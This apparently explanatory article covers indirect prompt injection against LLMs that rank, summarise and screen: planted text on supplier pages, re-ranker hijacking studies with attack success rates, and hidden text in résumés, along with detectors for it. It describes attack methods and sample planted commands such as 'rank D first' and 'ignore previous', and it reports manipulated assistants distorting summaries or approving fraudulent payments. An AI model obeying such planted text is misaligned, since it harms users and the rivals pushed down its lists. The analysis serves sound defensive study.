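# Manipulated AI rankings, summaries and labels, and when they become security failures

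## How text in a document can change what an AI says about it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers written requests. People and organisations now use LLMs to judge things as well as to write: to rank job applicants, review scientific papers, summarise email, flag malicious software and recommend products. The material usually comes from somebody else, often someone with a stake in the result. For example, job applicants write the résumés that a model scores, and manufacturers write the product pages that it bases its recommendations on.

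Applicants and manufacturers who want to look good on paper can now also try to influence the LLM that reads their documents. An LLM receives both its instructions and its material as text, so a sentence in the material can work as an instruction. Security researchers use the term prompt injection when someone other than the model's user or operator places text in its input to make the model act in the writer's interest. They call it indirect prompt injection when the text arrives inside something the model is supposed to process, such as a web page or an email. The person who planted the text doesn't need access to the AI system.

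### One request, step by step

Suppose a buyer at a small food company asks an AI assistant to rank five suppliers of cardboard packaging by price, reliability and delivery time.

The software around the model starts by running a web search and downloading some pages, such as the suppliers' own sites, a trade directory and perhaps a few reviews. It then reduces each page to plain text. Someone viewing a page in a browser will not notice white words on a white background or a comment in the source code. Plain text has no colour or size, and unless the software filters these passages out, the model receives them along with everything else.

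Next the software joins the assistant maker's standing instructions, the buyer's request and the text of the pages into one long sequence, usually with labels to mark where each part begins. The model uses this sequence to compute which token (a word or piece of a word) should come next, appends it, and repeats until it has produced a ranking of five names, with a line of reasons for each. The buyer reads the ranking and asks only the top two for quotes.

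Each supplier wrote part of that input by publishing a website. Supplier D now adds a line to its page telling AI systems to put D first. The model receives this line in the same sequence as the buyer's request. Nothing in the steps above prevents the model from following it, but many such attempts fail. Whether one works depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the input.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and material

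Programmers have largely solved a similar-looking problem in older software. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Careless programs built those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

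The software developer Simon Willison had this parallel in mind when he proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He was responding to examples by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence instructed the model to produce a taunt instead, and it did. Goodside then added a warning to the request that the text might contain such tricks, but GPT-3 still produced the taunt. Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with instructions in one slot and data in another, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how LLMs work.

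In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix exists. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, whereas an LLM processes everything it receives in the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can label the data, train the model to prioritise the real instructions, or scan for suspicious text, but none of these makes the model process instructions and data separately. David C prefers to call the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Supplier D, which has no standing to advise the buyer, does this by getting the buyer's assistant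 to give the advice.

A model that only predicts tokens could still learn to disregard commands in web pages nearly all the time. On its own, the point about next tokens shows only that nobody can guarantee this in the way that a parameterised query guarantees it for a database. The strength of the learned habit has to be measured, and *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) offered both a formal definition of the separation between instructions and data and a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. In the test, as *ASIDE* (2025) describes it, the experimenter takes an instruction and some data for it to work on, inserts an unrelated instruction, the probe, into one or the other, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out the probe when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. The test set has 9,160 such pairs.

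An unrelated probe is probably an easier case than supplier D's line, though, because an order about another subject looks out of place in a page about cardboard. Supplier D's line gives an order about which supplier to prefer, which is the subject the buyer raised.

There is also some evidence about what models rely on when they get this wrong. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes of a model's internal activity to measure who the model represents as the speaker of a piece of text. Text from a web page is labelled as tool output, but when it sounded like a user, the model represented it much as it represents a user's words. Before the model had generated a single token, the degree of this confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed. So the model does receive the labels in the buyer's request, but the style of the text can outweigh them.

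### From typed tricks to planted pages

The term "goal hijacking" comes from the same early period. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, used it for one of two attacks on GPT-3, the other being the extraction of an application's hidden instructions. Their attacker was a malicious user who typed directly into the application. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, such as one for correcting grammar, and put hostile text where the user's input would go. The attack succeeded if the model printed a string of the attacker's choosing instead of doing its task. The attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker gets the wanted output) was 58.6% on the GPT-3 version text-davinci-002 and 13.8% on the much smaller text-ada-001. Those models and rates are long out of date, but the idea of replacing the model's task with another one has lasted. For supplier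 D, that means replacing "rank by price, reliability and delivery time" with "rank D first".

A user who hijacks their own chat session mostly harms the company running the chat. A few months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the threat to third parties. Assistants had begun to retrieve web pages and emails, so anyone who could write a page could reach other people's models. The paper listed several routes, such as a public page that a search will find, an email to the victim, or a snippet that the victim copies and pastes. It also showed that planted text could copy itself into an assistant's memory and return in a later session.

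Most of their demonstrations gave the model a malicious side task, such as coaxing the user into revealing a name or following a fraudulent link. One group, under the heading of manipulated content, left the model at its proper job and corrupted the result. They tested these on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Greshake and colleagues put their text in comments in the source code of pages on their own machines, where a visitor would not see it, and got Bing Chat to:

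- summarise search results wrongly;
- deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize;
- insert advertising without disclosing it;
- avoid The New York Times as a source.

In the newspaper case, Bing Chat still listed the paper among its links when asked for American headlines, but left it out of the summary. When asked for evidence against the paper, it ran further searches and cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge, as though this showed a loss of credibility. The planted text specified only the goal, and the model found the supporting material by itself. Similarly, a buyer who asks the assistant why D came first may get a fluent answer with citations.

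Greshake and colleagues reported these as single demonstrations and gave no success rates. The demonstrations show that such manipulation was possible in early 2023, but not how often it would have worked on real users.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes "Top 10" lists to guide developers towards the risks that practitioners consider most serious. Its current list for LLM applications came out in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranks first for the third time running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That ranking is based on practitioners' votes, and injection would not make the top ten on a raw count of incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting injection hard, which means few clear cases reach a public database. That may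 well be true, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or went unnoticed. A manipulated ranking could easily go unnoticed, because no data leaks, nothing crashes, and the buyer gets an ordinary-looking list.

OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly than many researchers do, and includes input from legitimate users that accidentally changes the model's behaviour. The previous edition's entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, makes two points that apply directly to rankings. Injected text need not be visible to humans as long as the model processes it, and the possible harms include influence over critical decisions.

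A separate list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions with some independence. It came out in December 2025 with "Agent Goal Hijack" as its first entry. The term is broader here than in Perez and Ribeiro, where it meant making a model print a string. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains the entry with an example in which an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email thread, and a message planted in the thread makes the assistant send the whole conversation and its attachments to an outsider. The same slides list manipulated outputs among the results of goal hijacking, along with stolen data and hijacked workflows, so D's first place would qualify.

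### Four ways to move the ranking

Supplier D could reach the top of the buyer's list in several ways, and people tend to treat them as the same thing because the list looks the same in each case.

D can give the model an order, such as to rank D first or to leave out complaints about late deliveries. Text that tells the model what to do or conclude is called instruction injection. The order contains no information about cardboard, so a human buyer who read it would learn nothing in D's favour and might well strike D off the list. Considering how a buyer would react is therefore one fairly good way to recognise an order when it is visible.

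D can also plant hidden evidence without giving the model any instructions. An invisible paragraph on D's page might list certificates, delivery times and the phrases that buyers typically use in their requests. Researchers call this data injection. It is hard to defend against because even a model that never followed instructions on web pages would still have to weigh what the pages contain. The hidden material might even be true. If D really holds a food-safety certificate but mentions it only in invisible text, the ranking could be correct, and the problem is that a buyer who opens the page can't see the evidence behind the ranking. Some invisible text is also legitimate, such as the image descriptions that web designers routinely add to a page's code for blind visitors.

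A seller can make a visible false claim without knowing anything about AI. D's page promises, in large type, delivery within 24 hours, when it takes a week. The claim deceives a buyer who reads the page just as it distorts the model's ranking, and the law on advertising and fraud dealt with such lies long before LLMs existed. However, a buyer reading D's page knows that the claim comes from the seller, while an assistant may repeat it as plain fact, in what Greshake and colleagues describe as an authoritative tone that leads people to rely on the model too much.

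Finally, D can persuade honestly by publishing real prices, putting its strengths first, and laying out the page so that software can parse it easily. This ought to affect the ranking, because an assistant would be of no use to the buyer if no supplier's page could change its answers. So something is not a security bug just because D's text changed the output.

Real cases mix these. David C gives the example of a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's system to approve them for interview, which is both an order and concealed. Other cases are harder to classify. A visible question-and-answer section on D's page might ask which packaging supplier is best for food companies and answer that it is D. A human reader would see this as puffery, but it gives the model a ready-made answer to nearly the same question that the buyer typed. Given what Ye and colleagues found about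 style, the model probably distinguishes less sharply than the buyer between a boast and an instruction.

### Where the output goes

The harm also depends on how the ranking is used. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, OWASP's 2026 entry on misinformation covers credible but wrong output that influences "a human decision, automated workflow or an agent action", and the supplier ranking could influence any of these.

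In the original example, the buyer reads the AI's output and can open the five pages, notice that D's reviews are poor, and call someone. Checking is a real safeguard when the buyer does it, though a weaker one than it sounds. The agent list covers this problem under "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", and Sotiropoulos gives an example involving a supplier. An attacker plants an entry in an assistant's memory, which influences the assistant's check of a payment against policy requirements. The assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the requirements and the payment is safe. The employee relies on this and approves a fraudulent payment.

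A larger company might use the model to score two hundred suppliers, with software that forwards the best ten to the buyer. The scores then determine which suppliers the buyer sees. If D manipulates its way into the top ten, the supplier it pushes down to eleventh never reaches the buyer, however carefully the buyer examines the ten. Much of the damage falls on that eleventh supplier, who doesn't use the assistant, can't inspect the scores and will most likely never learn that the comparison took place. The size of the manipulation hardly matters unless it moves D past the cut-off. A rise from eleventh to tenth does more than a rise from ninetieth to thirtieth, because only the top ten are forwarded.

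When the output triggers an action, the manipulation can work without anyone reading the output. An agent that ranks the suppliers and then places the order turns D's planted line into a purchase. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. For a purchasing agent, that means D filling in its own orders on the buyer's account. Practitioners have become more worried about this. "Excessive agency", OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, described it as the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. A company can introduce this risk without changing the model or the web pages, simply by connecting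 an existing ranking tool to an ordering system.

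## Search re-rankers that promote the document addressing them

In the supplier example, the web search, the buyer's criteria and the wording of the answer all affect who comes first. To measure how much a planted line alone can change the ranking, researchers remove most of these factors and study the re-ranker. Many search systems first use a fast program, often one that only matches words, to pick perhaps a hundred passages out of millions. An LLM then acts as the re-ranker, sorting these passages by how well they answer the query. Its only output is the new order, which researchers can check against grades that human assessors have already given the passages for sets of test queries.

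### Three ways to sort passages

Suppose the buyer searches for how much weight a double-walled cardboard box can hold, and the first step returns four passages. Passage A gives load limits by box size. B explains that double walls are stronger but gives no figures, C compares cardboard with plastic crates, and D is supplier D's advertisement for printed boxes.

In pairwise ranking, the model compares two passages at a time and picks the one more relevant to the query. Four passages, A to D, make six pairs. Suppose A wins three of them, B two, C one and D none, so the order is A, B, C, D. If a line planted in D makes the model prefer D every time, D wins its three pairs, A falls to two wins, and the order becomes D, A, B, C. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Perić and colleagues, 2025) explains that because a hundred passages make 4,950 pairs, practical systems use a sorting algorithm that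 skips most of them.

In setwise ranking, the model gets a small group of passages and picks only the best one. Given all four, it picks A, then B from the remaining three and C from the last two, which takes three calls instead of six. With the planted line, it picks D in the first call. For longer lists, a common method called heapsort arranges the passages in a tree, compares each one with those directly below it, and moves the best one up. With a hundred passages and sets of four, a passage at the bottom of the tree has to be picked four times in a row to reach the top.

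In listwise ranking, the model receives the numbered passages together and writes the full order in one response. If the list is too long, the software moves a window along it and has the model sort the passages in each window in turn. D's planted line succeeds if the model writes D's label first.

Pointwise ranking, which scores each passage without showing the model the others, might avoid some of these problems, but neither of the two main studies described below tested it.

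### Scoring an order with nDCG@10

The usual measure of a ranking's quality is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places. Each passage has a grade from the assessors, here from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer). The measure divides the grade at place i by log₂(i + 1), so that a good passage counts for less the further down it appears, and adds up the results for the first ten places:

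DCG@10 = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 10

nDCG@10 is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order, and it runs from 0 to 1. Say A has grade 3, B has 2, C has 1 and D has 0.

| Place | Divisor | Order A, B, C, D | Order D, A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 → 3.00 | 0 → 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 → 1.26 | 3 → 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1 → 0.50 | 2 → 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0 → 0.00 | 1 → 0.43 |
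| Sum | | 4.76 | 3.32 |

The first order is the best possible, so it scores 4.76 / 4.76 = 1. The second scores 3.32 / 4.76 = 0.70. Moving one irrelevant passage to the top lowers the score by 0.30, even though A, B and C are still in the right order relative to each other.

### Changing the task or changing the standard

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of planted text. Both rely on a marker, an arbitrary label that the attacker puts in their own passage. In decision objective hijacking, the attacker tells the model to stop judging relevance and report which passage contains the marker. In decision criteria hijacking, the attacker still has the model choose the most relevant passage, but redefines relevance so that the marker outweighs everything else.

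The first kind is what Perez and Ribeiro call goal hijacking. It must match the ranker's answer format, such as a single letter, so the attacker needs to know something about the system. The second kind works without that knowledge, and Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat.

Their passages came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. In each trial, the model first ranked clean passages. The experimenters then added the text to a passage the model had not preferred and reran the ranking. For pairwise ranking, they matched a grade-3 passage with a lower-graded one and attacked the lower-graded one. For listwise ranking, they used four passages of descending grade and attacked the lowest-graded one. The appendix describes setwise trials in which they attacked all the grade-0 passages at once, but a later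 replication that follows the released code describes sets of four with one attacked passage.

An attack succeeded if the model switched to the attacked passage (pairwise), named it the best (setwise) or put it first (listwise). The table gives success rates on the 2019 data, rounded to whole percentages. The number in most model names is how many billions of parameters, the values learned in training, the model has.

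| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, objective | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 3 | 92 | 69 | 16 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 27 | 72 | 62 | 20 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 52 | 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 | 92 | 96 | 91 | 45 | 96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 59 | 100 |

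The top row is the most informative. In pairwise ranking, Qwen3-1.7B followed the changed task nearly every time but the changed standard of relevance almost never. So strange text at the end of a passage flips the choice only if the model can act on it. Applying a new definition of relevance is probably harder for a small model than spotting a marker.

Most conditions had about 4,000 trials, but the two collections contain only 43 and 54 queries with graded passages. The trials reuse these in many combinations, so they provide less evidence than 4,000 independent trials would.

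The listwise figures for the changed task need a correction. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiments and traced many unusable outputs to an error in that version of the attack text. The success rate excludes unusable outputs, so the 95% that Qian and colleagues reported for Gemma-3-27B in this condition is based on 256 usable trials. With a corrected text, Yin and colleagues got 93% from 3,815 usable trials for that model, but the rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 59% to 40%. They excluded this condition from further analysis.

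Elsewhere the two sets of results agree well, with an average difference of under six percentage points in pairwise and setwise ranking. Results for individual small models differed much more. For Qwen3-8B and the changed standard, the pairwise rate fell from 27% to 8% and the setwise rate rose from 62% to 84%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to differences in the computing environment. If that is right, the exact rate for a small model is unreliable.

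Qian and colleagues also ran a small test on real web pages, where the effect was much weaker. They collected the top ten Google results for each of ten popular queries and added the criteria text to the page that the model had ranked last, which could therefore rise by at most nine places. The average shift was between 2.1 and 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B, depending on how the ranking request was worded, and between 0.75 and 2.25 with Llama-3-70B. The larger model was less affected in this test, which contradicts the paper's main finding that stronger models are more vulnerable.

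Page length may be one factor in how often these attacks succeed. When Yin and colleagues extended the trials to other collections, attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, whose entries average 50 words, and less often on the arguments in Touché-2020, which average 292 words. A planted instruction makes up a smaller share of a longer text. However, attacks succeeded less often on a collection of medium-length scientific abstracts than its length would predict.

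### How the planted text changes the choice

Qian and colleagues attribute their results to the model failing to separate a document from instructions inside it, and failing to keep to the original standard when it meets a competing one. They also argue that comparing several documents makes models especially susceptible. Their data can't show that comparison causes this, because they include no trials in which the model scored passages one at a time.

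In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of models during a very similar task. The model chose the best of four web documents for a query, and the experimenters added to one of them an instruction to favour it. When the choice changed, they replaced individual components' outputs with those from the run without the instruction, to see which replacement restored the original choice. Only a few attention heads made much difference. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier parts of the text the model draws on at a given point.

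These attention heads copied the label of whichever option they attended to, rather than weighing the documents against each other, and the persuasive text changed where they attended. The researchers found this pattern in four families of open models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families used in the ranking studies. They analysed only successful attacks, so they can explain how persuasive text flips a choice but not how often it does.

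### Size, architecture and the place of the text

Yin and colleagues tested sixteen models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were generally easier to hijack. The attack's success rate rose fairly steadily with size in the Gemma-3 family but was erratic in Qwen3. The smallest Qwen3 model, at 0.6 billion parameters, followed the changed task in 99.9% of pairwise trials, more than any larger Qwen3 model.

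They then measured the damage to a full ranking. A word-matching program picked the top 100 passages for each query, and the experimenters added the attack text to every passage with grade 0. The model then ranked the 100 passages setwise with heapsort. The table shows nDCG@10 for some of the models on the 2019 queries, with the attack text at the back or the front of each attacked passage. The word-matching program alone scored 0.51.

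| Model | Clean | Objective, back | Objective, front | Criteria, back | Criteria, front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
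| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Across the fifteen models in this test, the average fell from 0.66 to 0.29. Three models barely changed, and excluding them, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.23. In nearly every such case, the operator would have got better results by switching off the LLM and keeping the word-matching order.

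The larger models lost more partly because they started with higher scores. But Llama-3.3-70B also lost a larger share of its clean score than Qwen3-0.6B did, 80% compared with 55% when averaged over the four attacks.

The text's position in the document also mattered. In Qian and colleagues' data, the changed standard worked on Qwen3-32B in 95% of pairwise trials with the text at the back and 59% with it at the front, although they had described the attack as insensitive to position. In the full rankings, Yin and colleagues found significantly more damage from text at the back for 14 of the 15 models, with an average gap of 0.11 in nDCG@10. With the changed task, text at the back ruined Llama-3.1-8B's ranking, while text at the front left it slightly better than word matching. A search system that truncates long pages would therefore sometimes accidentally remove text placed where it is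 most effective.

The three models that resisted the attacks did so for different reasons. Gemma-3-1B resisted because it could hardly rank at all, and its clean score was less than half that of word matching. Attack success rates against the two Flan-T5 models averaged about 3% in pairwise and setwise ranking, and the models' nDCG@10 stayed the same or rose slightly under attack. Flan-T5-XL also matched the clean score of Llama-3.1-8B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

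Flan-T5 is an encoder–decoder model. Its encoder processes the whole input, relating each word to the words before and after it, and its decoder writes the answer. The other models are decoder-only and process text strictly from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that the encoder makes an instruction at the end of the input less dominant, and that Flan-T5's training on filling gaps in text helps it detect material that doesn't belong, but they did not test either explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, was as vulnerable as ordinary models of its size.

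The evidence that the encoder–decoder design resists injected instructions comes from a single model family, Flan-T5, which may simply be worse at following unfamiliar instructions. It could not produce a usable listwise ranking even without an attack. Other T5-based re-rankers are easy to fool by other means. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, manipulated monoT5 by adding words from its prompt format to documents. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, put the search query three times at the start of an unrelated passage, and the smaller monoT5 model ranked that passage in the top five of a hundred 61% of the time. Repeating the query is data injection, so it may still work on a re-ranker that ignores injected instructions.

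### What one attacker could achieve

To reproduce the collapse in ranking quality, an attacker would have to know which of the hundred retrieved passages are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. Yin and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Supplier D controls only one page. If its passage moves to the top, every other passage drops by at most one place, which lowers nDCG@10 by at most about 0.4 under the formula above. Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.66 in the worst condition, so the drop must have come from many planted passages together.

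The trials with two or four passages are closer to D's situation, since only one passage carries the text. But they make the job easier, because D has to beat one or three rivals only once. In a heapsort over a hundred passages, D might need four wins in a row. If D had a 90% chance at each step and the steps were independent, its overall chance would be 66%. The steps probably aren't independent, because wording that wins one set will tend to win the next, so the true figure should be between 66% and 90%.

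Users can also be seriously harmed when nDCG@10 drops only modestly. If an assistant answers from the top passage alone, moving D to the top determines the whole answer.

All of these trials start with the attacked passage already on the short list. In practice it may not get there, because the added text changes the passage that the first step has to match. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tested product descriptions and found that criteria-type text pushed the attacker's description off a short list of ten in about 40% of cases.

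The models also all came out by mid-2025, and newer ones differ widely. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), planted text raised the scores of scientific papers in 76% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash but in under 10% with GPT-5.4. Re-ranking may lag behind the newest models, however, because it takes so many calls that operators have a good reason to use small, cheap models. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counted 123 calls per query to find the top ten by setwise heapsort. The paper's own method shows the model all the remaining passages at once and asks for the best and the worst. Under that method, D would need to win only one comparison, but against up to 99 rivals, and the older success rates give little idea of how often it would.

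The kind of text that works may be changing too. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) edited web pages that two newer Claude models then used to recommend businesses, as reported in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. Plain claims that a business ranked first, and ready-made lists with it at the top, generally worked better than commands. A filter that looks only for commands would miss such claims.

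## Résumés with hidden text in automated hiring

Job applicants who hide text in their résumés also tend to plant claims rather than commands. The best evidence comes from hireEZ, whose recruiting software matches applicants to jobs. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the company's systems for text that software can extract but a person can't see. The study's detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%.

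The résumés come from two collections. One holds 83,277 from hireEZ's matching product, about 5,000 for each month from July 2024 to November 2025, so it shows recent changes in detail. The other holds 113,405 from applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and sort applications. It covers July 2019 to December 2025 and shows the longer trend, though only by half-year.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

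Applicants can hide text in a PDF much as supplier D could on a web page, by putting white text on a white background. They can also shrink the text to one-point type, push it past the edge of the page or put it behind something else. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that check for a mismatch between what a reader would see and what the software extracts.

The Hybrid Cascade Detector starts with fixed rules. It flags a piece of text if any of these holds:

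- The font is smaller than about 4 points.
- The text colour is nearly the same as the background. The detector treats each colour as a point with red, green and blue coordinates and flags distances under 15. Black and white are 442 apart.
- The area around the text, drawn as an image, has almost uniform brightness.
- Less than 1.5% of that area differs from the background, meaning that the text leaves almost no ink on the page.

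About 98% of résumés trigger none of these rules. For the rest, an LLM (GPT-5 in this study) receives only the excerpts that triggered a rule and classifies each as an apparent attempt to influence screening or an apparent accident, such as a fragment of a watermark. One apparent attempt is enough to flag the résumé.

The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer draws every page as an image and gives the images and the full extracted text to a model that can process both. The model lists any text missing from the images and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. Because this method doesn't depend on rules, it can catch tricks that no rule covers. But the model sometimes reports visible text as hidden, especially in long documents. The analyzer also takes 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and 0.01 cents for the cascade detector. The researchers therefore used the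 cascade detector alone for the full count.

Filters that look only at wording are poor at detecting hidden text in résumés. The researchers ran three general prompt injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text that both new detectors had caught. Two found only seven and five of the 100. The third found 87, but it flagged so many ordinary résumés that fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. A line such as "Python, Java, SQL" reads the same whether or not the applicant hid it, so detecting it requires comparing the text with the visible page. That comparison doesn't check whether the text is true, so an invented job in ordinary black type passes both new detectors.

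### Is 1% a lower bound?

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, and Duke University's account of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), reports "at least 1%". This claim can be tested using the researchers' own checks. Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés in the recent collection, and the researchers examined some of these by hand.

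| Which detector flagged it | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Visual analyzer only | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | unknown |

The last column multiplies each group's size by its confirmed share. The cascade detector, which produced the headline figure, flagged 517 + 276 = 793 résumés, about 70 more than the estimated 517 + 166 + 41 = 724 true cases that the two detectors found together. Sampling error in the 60% share doesn't account for the whole gap, since a true share of 70% would raise the total only to 751. If the cascade detector is equally precise everywhere (about 86%), some 1,750 of its 2,030 flags are true cases, which is 0.9% of all the résumés.

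The lower-bound claim could still be right if both detectors missed enough cases. A hand check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but the sample is too small to rule out many missed cases. If a share p of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For p = 1% that is 37%, and for p = 3% it is just under 5%, the usual cut-off for ruling a value out. The check therefore rules out only values of p above roughly 3%. Three per cent of 61,151 is about 1,800 résumés, far more than the 724 known cases, and would bring the true rate to about 4%.

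Only 69 missed cases, about one in 900 unflagged résumés, would bring the true total up to 793. At that rate, a check of 100 unflagged résumés would find nothing nine times out of ten. So 1% is a sensible estimate of the share of résumés with this kind of hidden text. The true figure may well be higher, but the data don't establish 1% as a minimum.

Companies that screen résumés report similar or higher rates. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, cites estimates of 1% from the hiring platform Greenhouse and roughly 10% from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. ManpowerGroup's Max Leaming told The Independent that the 10% applied to résumés scanned with a new AI system, and that the share of all résumés was probably in single digits. Leaming's figure covers hidden text in general, which may include the accidental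 kind that the cascade detector tries to screen out.

### A rise in 2024, and cases from before LLM screening

In the longer collection, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the recent collection, it fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. The résumés contain no information about motives, so both explanations are guesses.

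Kingery gives a very different impression, reporting that the number of flagged résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The two accounts are compatible because Zhang and colleagues estimated monthly totals by multiplying the flagged share by the number of résumés hireEZ handled. If the share fell by a third while the total rose sevenfold, the number of résumés handled must have grown about tenfold. The rise in flagged résumés matters to the people who have to check them, but it doesn't mean applicants became more likely to hide text.

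The study's term, "prompt injection", fits its 2019 cases poorly. The term was coined three years later, and few employers can have been screening with LLMs in 2019. Those applicants hid skills, experience and other job-related text in their résumés, presumably to get through keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues count these cases because the text was relevant to hiring and hidden. Much of what they measured is therefore an older practice, although LLMs now read the hidden text too.

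### Keywords far more often than commands

The researchers had an LLM sort the hidden text into instructions and data. Data made up 90.5% of the cases in the recent collection and 95.7% in the longer one. Lists of skills were the most common type of data, and others included work experience, certificates and requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. These percentages imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction.

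Most of those instructions combined several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore what came before and then to recommend hiring the applicant. Over a quarter were as simple as "Hire Me". None used the strings of near-gibberish that researchers generate by computer to exploit a particular model. News coverage has blurred the distinction between instructions and data. Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) reports that the study found concealed instructions in at least 1% of résumés, more than ten times the study's actual figure.

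In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added several kinds of hidden text to résumés built from LinkedIn profiles and had models from 2025 and earlier rate how well each applicant matched a job. On most models, invented work experience raised the rating more often than a plain instruction did, and keywords usually worked least well. Applicants who hide text mostly use keywords, which would be the least effective method if these results hold generally.

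However, those models read the whole résumé. Many commercial systems split a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and match these against the job's requirements, before any LLM assesses it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this process would often discard a hidden instruction but put a hidden list of skills straight into the skills field. This would explain why applicants prefer keywords, but nobody has tested it on hireEZ's system.

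### One added sentence in a pool of ten

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on how commands and boasts affect a ranking. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the openly available DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave each model a real job advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic résumés in random order, and had it rank all ten with no ties. The advertisement asked for at least five years' experience, which every candidate had.

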